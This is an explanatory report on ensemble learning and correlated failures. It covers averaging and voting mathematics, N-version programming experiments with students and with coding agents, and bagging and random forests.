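# Ensemble learning and whether combining models makes them safer to rely on

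## What an ensemble is and what robustness means

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, whose outputs are combined into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles from decision trees, neural networks and, in recent years, large language models. They usually do this to improve accuracy, because different models make different mistakes and some of these cancel when the outputs are combined. They also hope that the ensemble will be safer to rely on than any single model, either because it fails less often on unfamiliar inputs or because its members' answers diverge on those inputs, which can serve as a warning. Both benefits depend on the members not making the same mistake at the same time, and engineers have to measure how far they avoid this.

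In this report, a model is a rule with many adjustable numbers that turns an input into a prediction. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam"; another model might predict a house's price from its size and location. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit a collection of examples with known answers, called the training set. A model can fit those examples closely and still do badly on others, so its developers hold back further examples, called the test set, and count the model's errors on them. *Random Forests*, a chapter of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, reports tests of spam filters on 1,536 emails, where 75 wrong answers make an error rate of 4.9%. The test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Such data are called in-distribution, and a test score strictly measures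 in-distribution performance.

### Averaging, voting and disagreement

When the prediction is a number, the simplest way to combine members is to average their outputs. When it is a category, the ensemble can use the members' most common answer, which is called voting. If the members output a probability for every category, the ensemble can average those probabilities instead. Any of these methods can give some members more weight than others.

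For averages there is an exact relation between error and disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived from the remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. Call the true value t, the members' predictions v₁ to v_M, and their average a. Each member's error splits into two parts:

vᵢ − t = (vᵢ − a) + (a − t)

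Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term, 2(vᵢ − a)(a − t), averages to zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(a − t)² = mean of (vᵢ − t)² − mean of (vᵢ − a)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. Suppose three models predict 8, 10 and 15 degrees and the true temperature is 10. The average is 11, with a squared error of 1. The members' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, with a mean of 9.67. The predictions' squared distances from the average are 9, 1 and 16. The spread is the mean of these distances, 8.67, and 9.67 − 8.67 = 1.

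Because the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members. It can, however, be larger than the error of the best member. In the example, the member that predicted 10 was exactly right, and the average was less accurate, so the ensemble is useful only to someone who could not have picked that member in advance.

One can also compute the spread without knowing the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it is a lower bound on the members' mean squared error, so wide disagreement guarantees that some members are far off. But members can agree and still be wrong. If all three models predict 15 when the truth is 10, the spread is zero and the squared error is 25. Krogh and Vedelsby add that networks with a strong shared bias compute very similar functions and therefore agree even on inputs outside the training set. They also tested disagreement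 as a guide to choosing training examples, using five small networks that learned a simple wave-shaped function. Picking each new example as the point of greatest disagreement among 800 random candidates gave significantly lower error than picking examples at random. However, all the candidates came from the range on which the networks were learning, so the experiment shows only that disagreement is informative within that range.

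The identity holds only for squared error when the ensemble averages its models' predictions. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, note that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They derive similar decompositions for several other measures of error, but find no equally simple result for votes scored as right or wrong. For those votes, whether disagreement helps depends on the true answers.

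### How correlation limits the gain

How much does one gain from more members? Take M equally good members. Each one's error averages zero over repeated training and has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r, the error correlation. At r = 1 the members err in step; at r = 0 their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances over all M² pairings of members, divided by M². Of those pairings, M match a member with itself and contribute s² each, and M(M − 1) match two different members and contribute r·s² each. The total simplifies to

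r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

Adding members shrinks only the second term, so when r is zero or above, the variance cannot fall below r·s². The table shows the variance of the average as a share of one member's variance.

| Error correlation r | 1 member | 10 members | 100 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
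| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Odds Law* (2026), a preprint on groups of problem-solvers, expresses the same limit as an effective number of members, which it puts at no more than 1/r. At a correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand voters therefore concentrate no better than about ten independent ones. Negative correlation would do better than zero, but Louppe's thesis *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves that r cannot be negative for members that are built on one training set and differ only in their random seeds.

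Giving each member its own data removes only part of the correlation. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, traces the floor for ensembles of decision trees to two mechanisms: the trees reuse the same training examples, and trees grown independently discover similar rules. The rules remain similar even when no two trees share an example. The formula also does not cover an error that all members have on average. If each thermometer in a set reads two degrees high, so does their mean, and adding more thermometers of the same make does not correct it.

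### A vote of three

If three members each err on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of inputs. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong on 10% of inputs, the same as a single member.

A majority vote can be wrong more often than each of its members, which is worse than when all the members err on the same inputs. Suppose that in a three-member ensemble, A and B are wrong on one 5% of inputs, B and C on another 5%, and A and C on a third. Each member errs on 10% of inputs, but the majority errs on 15%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound showing that a majority vote errs at most twice as often as its members do on average.

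The optimistic case dates back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if jurors judge independently and are each right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the independence assumption usually fails. Even if a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, they have heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. Similarly, models that learned from the same data can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate.

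Common causes of error also limit how much voting can help. Suppose that 5% of inputs are misleading, and that each member errs on 80% of those and about 6.3% of the rest. Each member's overall error rate is still 10%. Even if the members err independently within each group of inputs, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 5.6% of inputs, and that of a very large ensemble on about 5%. Adding members doesn't help with the misleading inputs, because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them.

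### Scoring a model's confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

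A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore also report negative log-likelihood, which for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance scores 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry. If she had said 99%, she would have scored 4.61 on the dry day. The score is zero only when the forecaster is completely confident in the right answer, and she minimises her expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Scores with this second property are called strictly proper scoring rules (*A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, 2021).

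Averaging probabilities improves this score when members differ. If one member gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, while their separate penalties average 1.20. If both give it 0.01, the average is also 0.01 and the penalty stays at 4.61.

Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 were markedly overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families are both accurate and well calibrated, so the earlier finding no longer holds for neural networks in general. A model's measured calibration also depends on the data used to measure it and may differ on other data.

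### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail may be running on this year's. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not, as when a road sign classifier trained on summer photographs is used on signs covered in snow. In label shift, the categories become more or less common, as when a diagnostic model moves from a specialist clinic, where half the patients have the disease, to a general practice, where few do. In concept shift, the link between input and answer changes, as when the same house sells for less after interest rates rise. An input may also belong to no category in the training set.

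The algebra of averages and votes still holds under all of this, but the numbers that go into it change. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman write both the correlation between two trees and the variance as functions of the input, so a low error correlation on an in-distribution test set does not guarantee a low one under shift. If snow confuses each sign classifier in a different way, averaging helps and the spread of their predictions gives a warning, but neither may be true if snow hides the one feature they all rely on.

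### What "robust" can mean

Writers on machine learning use "robust" for at least three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The most familiar is staying accurate under shift, as when a classifier still reads a road sign correctly through snow. The second is signalling likely errors. A classifier that misreads the sign may still be useful if its confidence drops when it does. Guo and colleagues have this in mind when they want a car to rely more on its other sensors, or a diagnosis system to hand over to a doctor, wherever a network's confidence is low. (Low confidence can reflect noise in the data or a lack of knowledge, a distinction emphasized in later work on neural-network ensembles.) The third is resistance to adversarial inputs, which somebody has chosen to cause errors, such as a stop sign with stickers placed to make the classifier read a speed limit.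 Wood and colleagues mention claims that diverse ensembles resist attacks and claims that they counteract covariate shift, and note that the works behind these claims share no common approach to diversity.

Averaging the members' predictions matters for accuracy, and the spread of those predictions matters for detecting when they may be wrong. Resistance to attack needs a separate argument, because the calculations for variance and votes assume that inputs arrive at random, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that every member gets wrong.

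### Why joint failures matter more than averages

Average accuracy is a reasonable measure for a spam filter, because each mistake does little harm. In a car with three pedestrian detectors that vote, a miss by one detector does no harm because the other two outvote it. Harm occurs in the rare cases when they miss the same pedestrian. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several redundant parts fail at once for one shared reason.

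*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that a committee's unanimous approval can be evidence that a proposal is bad, if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, if ten members each independently approve 80% of good proposals, all ten approve a good proposal only 11% of the time. If they all wrongly approve the same 20% of bad proposals, a bad proposal wins unanimous approval 20% of the time.

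Average accuracy barely reflects the difference. If three members each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three fail together on one input in a billion. If instead one in ten of each member's failures has a cause common to all three, they fail together on about one input in 10,000. That is 100,000 times as often, yet each member is still 99.9% accurate. A test set the size of the 1,536 emails would most likely contain no input on which all three fail. The one-in-a-billion figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which software engineers tested experimentally in the 1980s.

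## Independently written programs that failed together, 1978 to 2026

Running three copies of a program on three computers protects against a broken chip, but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains it. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis, two computer scientists at UCLA, proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. An N-version system is like an ensemble whose members are written by programmers instead of trained.

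If each version fails on a share p of inputs and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three versions fails on about 3p² of inputs and a vote of five on about 10p³. At p = 0.001, the vote of three fails on about three inputs in a million and the vote of five on about one in a hundred million.

Engineers wanted this gain because they cannot establish very high reliability by testing alone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that testers who want 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands need about 4,600 demands without a failure. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Airliner flight-control software is usually required to have at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and nobody can run a test that long. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to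 a modest standard and multiply the failure rates.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people who solve a difficult problem separately still tend to make the same mistakes, for instance at boundary cases. Confidence in independence was high at the time, and they mention a suggestion that companies could buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

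Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes as points in a plane, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine versions came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. To be accepted, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

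Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed on between 2 and 9,656 inputs, with an average of 702 over all 27 versions. But their failures coincided far more often than they would by chance. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs and version 20, from Irvine, on 936. If these failures were independent, the two versions would fail together on about 2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 2 inputs. They failed together on 325. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them.

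The same calculation for all 351 pairs, corrected for inputs on which more than two versions fail, gives an expected total of about 127 inputs with two or more failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed total was 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations higher (Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51). At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, but the expected number would be below one if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

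One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can test this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with both other points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with one on each side. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first version failed every time the second did. Neither the specification nor contact between the programmers caused the fault.

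Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but more than one version failed on the same input only eight times.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing may remove individual slips and leave shared misconceptions behind. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) provides some support for the second explanation. In an earlier experiment with reactor-shutdown software, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

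### Why hard inputs defeat several versions at once

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that having separate teams write programs is not enough to make their failures independent. They consider all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification and define the difficulty of input x, θ(x), as the share of those programs that fail on it. The mean of θ(x) over all inputs is p, the failure rate of an average version.

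Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, therefore,

P(both fail) = mean of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The second step is the definition of variance. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability p², so the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds p². It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected from independence.

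The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.001, so independent versions would fail together on one input in a million. Two versions actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times as often. The error correlation in this example is only about 0.1, which still leaves most of the benefit of averaging ten members but makes a safety calculation that multiplies small failure rates far too optimistic.

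Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficult inputs were, so they assumed some plausible distributions. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest one in 100,000 cause a tenth of programs to fail. A vote among five versions then fails about 100 times less often than a single version, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

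The obvious response is to make the teams work differently, so that different inputs are hard for them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. If the difficulties under methods A and B are θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) = p_A·p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

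Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Even when this isn't the case, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A·θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B².

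Bishop describes a real case of negative correlation in reactor protection software. One version's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and another version's fault only a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input. The same study also found strongly positive correlations, mostly from problems in the specification that both teams had used. An engineer cannot work out from the algebra which methods will have different hard inputs.

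### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, argued that the 1986 result reflected poor development practice, including a "casual programming process" with too little testing. Knight and Leveson reply in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Versions in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly had failed on 27%, although they concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The students who wrote Knight and Leveson's versions had also tested their own programs before the 200-case acceptance test. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults.

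The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment, with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answer that this experiment counted faults in the code and did not test whether the programs failed together. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A group under Eckhardt that included Kelly ran the statistical test on 20 programs from a NASA project with a similar development method, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

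Joseph also questioned what counts as failure. If most versions are wrong but give different answers, there is no majority, so the system does not act on a false result. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on the application. A Swedish railway system with two versions safely turns its signals red when the versions disagree, but an aircraft in flight needs an answer or a backup that can supply one.

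The critics have a better case on the size of the effect. Bishop points out that the launch program combines many conditions with a logical OR, so one wrong condition has no visible effect if another is already true. Inputs on which all the other conditions are false expose the internal errors of every version at once. This can multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred even if the internal errors are independent, which may make the launch program something of a worst case. Stricter development also helped. In a later flight-control experiment, votes of three failed about 13 times less often than single versions, and after a second acceptance test 11 of 12 versions had no known fault. In the NASA project, where the OR effect had little scope, Bishop puts the average improvement at only four times, because several teams had misunderstood the same things. (The figures in Knight and Leveson's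 reply imply a larger improvement, about thirtyfold.)

The 1986 experiment showed a substantial gain from voting. Its published counts imply that a vote of three versions would fail on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with 702 for a single version. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions did not fail independently on their problem, and that reliability estimates which assume independence may be too optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the A320, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted useful communication between engineers.

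### The same task for coding agents

Writing a program several times used to be expensive, which limited N-version programming to a few critical systems. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents the original launch specification. They combined five agent systems with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on one million random inputs.

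The table compares the two experiments. Ron and colleagues report all the 2026 figures except the last, which is calculated from their counts. The expected joint failures and both voting figures for 1986 are also calculated from counts.

| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
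| Expected number under independence | 127 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures of one version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures of a vote of three | 37 | 130.99 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The failures were again not independent, even between versions written by different agents or in different languages. Among 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest one, and the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

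Yet voting cut the mean number of failures by two thirds, and 68% of the possible three-version votes (11,844 of 17,296) had no failures at all, compared with 56% of single versions. Both results hold because some failures were shared between versions and others were confined to one. No three-version vote failed on more than 419 inputs, and in each of the three languages exactly 419 inputs caused two or more versions to fail. The totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. If they did, 5,406 of the possible votes would include at least two of the 18, and the average over all votes would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 131 failures, almost exactly the reported mean.

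On this reading, 157 of the 387 failures of an average single version (18/48 × 419) come from the shared inputs, and voting reduces them only to 131. The test of independence detects these shared failures. Voting removes nearly all of the other 230, which versions hardly ever share. Most of those come from a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs, so outvoting that program accounts for most of the improvement in the mean.

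Ron and colleagues regard the improvement as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile. The method is useful to someone who cannot tell which version is bad. But random testing takes less effort and can catch a program that fails on 1% of inputs. Such a program has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. A program with the fault behind the 419 shared failures would pass 1,000 tests about two times in three. The choice of agent also mattered. None of the 11 admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so any one of them alone did better than the average vote. However, this is one task with one attempt per combination, and another run could give a different ranking.

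### How much of the expected gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they simulated majority votes and counted a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. They then divided the actual improvement over the average member by the improvement that independent failures would have brought.

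This ratio was 0.43 for votes of three and 0.44 for votes of five. The share of solved problems rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three votes and 0.91 with five. When all the programs came from one model, the ratio fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages helped a little, but mixing prompts made almost no difference, even though one prompt style included an explicit request for unconventional solutions. These results partly support Littlewood and Miller's advice to vary the method, but most of the available variety comes from using different models.

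Using the best model alone still worked better than voting. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, so these figures may not apply to the best current systems. Their independence baseline also treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, unequal difficulty alone would keep the ratio below one, but joint failures reduce the benefit of voting by the same amount whatever their cause.

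They also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had made the same mistake of using the overall dimensions of a grid and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Those 34 programs still failed in 16 different patterns, so counting distinct patterns of failure can overstate how differently the programs approach a problem.

On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Some of the difference may arise because each problem had about 21 edge cases but only ten ordinary tests, and more tests make the same correlation easier to detect.

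## Bagging and random forests, 1990 to 2001

The programmers of an N-version system at least have different habits. Models trained by the same procedure on the same data have much less to make them differ, so whoever wants an ensemble has to find or create differences. Neural networks already have one source of difference, because their training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that an ensemble of similar networks can reduce the error that remains after careful tuning. Its keywords include fault-tolerant computing, the field in which N-version programming arose.

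The standard procedure for growing a decision tree has no randomness, so it produces the same tree every time from the same data. In the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists found ways to make it produce many different trees.

### Decision trees and their instability

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input. In a spam filter, the first question might be whether an email contains more than three exclamation marks. The answer determines the next question, and so on until the email reaches an end point, or leaf. The leaf's prediction is the most common category among the training examples that reached it. If the tree predicts a number, the prediction is the average of the known answers for those examples.

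To grow a tree, an algorithm tries every feature, such as the number of exclamation marks, with every possible threshold. It keeps the split that best separates the categories, then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

A small change in the data can change the whole tree. Suppose that the best split on exclamation marks sorts 801 of 1,000 training emails correctly and the best split on message length sorts 800. Replacing two emails can make message length the better first split. That split divides the emails into different groups, so every later search runs on different data and may choose different splits. Some researchers have tried to grow more stable single trees, as Li (2001) did in *Instability of Decision Tree Classification Algorithms*, but Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, made use of the instability.

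### Bagging

With many separate training sets, one could grow a tree on each and average the results. Usually there is only one training set. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, imitated the others by resampling:

1. From a training set of N examples, draw N at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples appear several times in the resample and others not at all.
2. Grow a tree on the resample.
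3. Repeat both steps, for instance 50 times.
4. Combine the trees' predictions by averaging or voting.

"Bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating", because statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap. The table gives some of Breiman's error rates for trees and for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the most similar training example. He averaged each rate over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets or, for the simulated waveform data, over 100 fresh test sets.

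| Data set | Single tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1% | 19.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 7.9% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Bagging improved the trees on every data set but did not change the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifiers. In the variance formula, the correlation between the errors of classifiers trained on different resamples is well below 1 for trees and close to 1 for nearest-neighbour classifiers. A given training example appears in about 63% of resamples. In a problem with two categories, bagging can change the prediction for an input only if the input's nearest neighbour is missing from at least half of the resamples, and with 100 resamples the chance of that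 is below 1%.

Most of the gain came from the early resamples. On the waveform data, the error was 21.8% with 10 resamples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with both 50 and 100. The variance formula predicts this pattern when the members' errors are correlated. Bagging also improved trees that predict numbers, reducing mean squared error by 21% to 46% on five data sets.

Bagging can also do harm. Breiman simulated a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, with 30 features and only 60 examples. When an algorithm selected a few of the 30 features, the choice was unstable, and bagging usually helped. When the regression used nearly all of them, it was fairly stable, and bagging made it worse. Averaging had little variance to remove, and the resamples are only an approximation to fresh data. (Breiman counted neural networks among the unstable methods, but bagging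 can harm large modern ones, because each member sees fewer distinct examples.)

Voting can also be less accurate than using a single tree. Suppose that 90% of inputs of a certain kind belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2, and that a tree from a random resample picks category 1 with probability 0.6. A single tree is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A large vote always picks category 1 and is right 90% of the time. If the probability of picking category 1 is 0.4 instead, a single tree is right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%. Bagging therefore amplifies the trees' tendency to pick one category over the other, even if that category is usually wrong, as it can be after a distribution shift.

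### Testing on the left-out examples

The chance that one draw misses a particular example is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. For large N this approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%. Breiman tried resamples twice as large, which leave out about 14% of the examples, and found no gain in accuracy.

The examples left out of each tree's training sample can be used to test the ensemble without a separate test set. In an ensemble of 100 trees, about 37 are trained without a given example. The out-of-bag error is the ensemble's error rate when only those trees vote on each example. In his 2001 paper *Random Forests*, Breiman cites earlier evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a test set the same size as the training set.

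The out-of-bag error estimate tends to be slightly too high, because each vote uses only about a third of the trees. Wikipedia's *Out-of-bag error* cites a study by Janitza and Hornung that found it was too high in small samples with equally common categories, many features and weak effects.

A more serious limitation is that out-of-bag examples come from the training set, so the out-of-bag error only estimates performance on data from the same distribution. In the 2001 paper, it was too low on just one of the eight numerical data sets, a robot arm, where it was 3.7 and the test error was 4.2. Breiman attributed this to the data having a separate test set, which may have been slightly harder than the training set. If so, a small difference between the two sets was enough to make the estimate optimistic.

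Repeated examples cause a similar problem. To balance the categories in his 1996 heart-attack data, Breiman included nine copies of each of the 77 patients who died. Leaving out one copy hardly matters when a tree was trained on the others. His random test sets also contained copies of patients in the training data, so the fall in error from 4.9% to 2.8% is poor evidence of how well bagging would work on new patients.

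### Random subspaces and random forests

Bagged trees still resemble one another, because a feature that gives the best first split in one resample often does so in others. Tin Kam Ho of Bell Laboratories varied the features instead of the examples. She introduced this idea in *Random Decision Forests* and developed it in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (1998). Each tree uses all the training examples but only a random selection of the features, typically half.

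Ho measured how often two trees gave the same answer on test data. On a DNA data set with 180 features, pairs of her trees agreed on 75% of inputs, compared with 91% for bagged trees. On images of letters, the figures were 66% and 82%. Her individual trees were sometimes less accurate than the bagged ones, but her ensembles were more accurate. The method did not do well on data with few features and few examples, where a tree needs more than half of the available information. Ho expected it to work best when features are redundant.

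Ho's method may have an advantage when the data change after training. If a sensor that supplies one feature breaks, the predictions of about half the trees do not change, because those trees never use that feature. Ho did not test this, and the method would not help if the fault affected many features at once.

Breiman's random forest algorithm grows each tree to full size on its own resample of the data, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each split. With 100 trees, the error was 17.2% on the waveform data and 20.6% on the glass data, lower than for bagging in 1996. On the diabetes data it was 24.2%, slightly higher than for bagging. Banfield, Hall and colleagues later compared bagging with seven other methods on 57 data sets in *A Comparison of Decision Tree Ensemble Creation Techniques*. The best method was significantly more accurate than bagging on only eight of them,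 so the choice between these methods often matters less than using many trees instead of one.

Breiman also tested whether forests were robust to mistakes in the training labels by changing 5% of the labels at random in nine data sets. The forests' error rates rose by at most 7.9% of their previous value, and on two data sets they fell. This shows that forests tolerate random mislabelling, but the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs.

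### A bound from strength and correlation

Breiman's 2001 paper also gives an upper limit on a forest's error. The margin for an input is the share of trees that vote for the right category minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong one. The forest is wrong when the margin is negative. The forest's strength, S, is the average margin over all inputs, and r is the average correlation between the trees' individual contributions to the margin. With two categories, r is the average correlation between the trees' errors.

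The argument has three steps:

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, a margin with average S falls below zero on at most (variance of the margin)/S² of inputs.
2. In a large forest, the variance of the margin is at most r times the average variance of one tree's contribution.
3. Each contribution is −1, 0 or 1, which keeps that average variance at or below 1 − S².

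Together these give

error of the forest ≤ r(1 − S²)/S²

Suppose there are two categories and each tree is right 80% of the time. Then S = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and (1 − S²)/S² = 0.64/0.36 = 1.78. At r = 0.1, the forest errs on at most 17.8% of inputs, barely better than one tree's 20%. At r = 0.05, the limit is 8.9%. At r = 0.5, it is 89%, too high to be useful.

Breiman measured strength and correlation in a simulation with ten categories and 1,000 features that each carry very little information. The table adds the bound, calculated from his figures.

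| Features considered at each split | Strength | Correlation | Bound | Average tree's error | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.012 | 251% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 88% | 65% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.065 | 76% | 60% | 2.8% |

The bound ranks the three forests correctly but is far above their actual errors, and Breiman expected it to be loose. He valued it for showing that a forest needs both strong trees and low correlation between them, though improving one tends to worsen the other. On sonar data with 60 features, strength stopped rising once the algorithm considered about four features at each split. The correlation kept rising, and beyond about eight features the forest's error gradually rose too.

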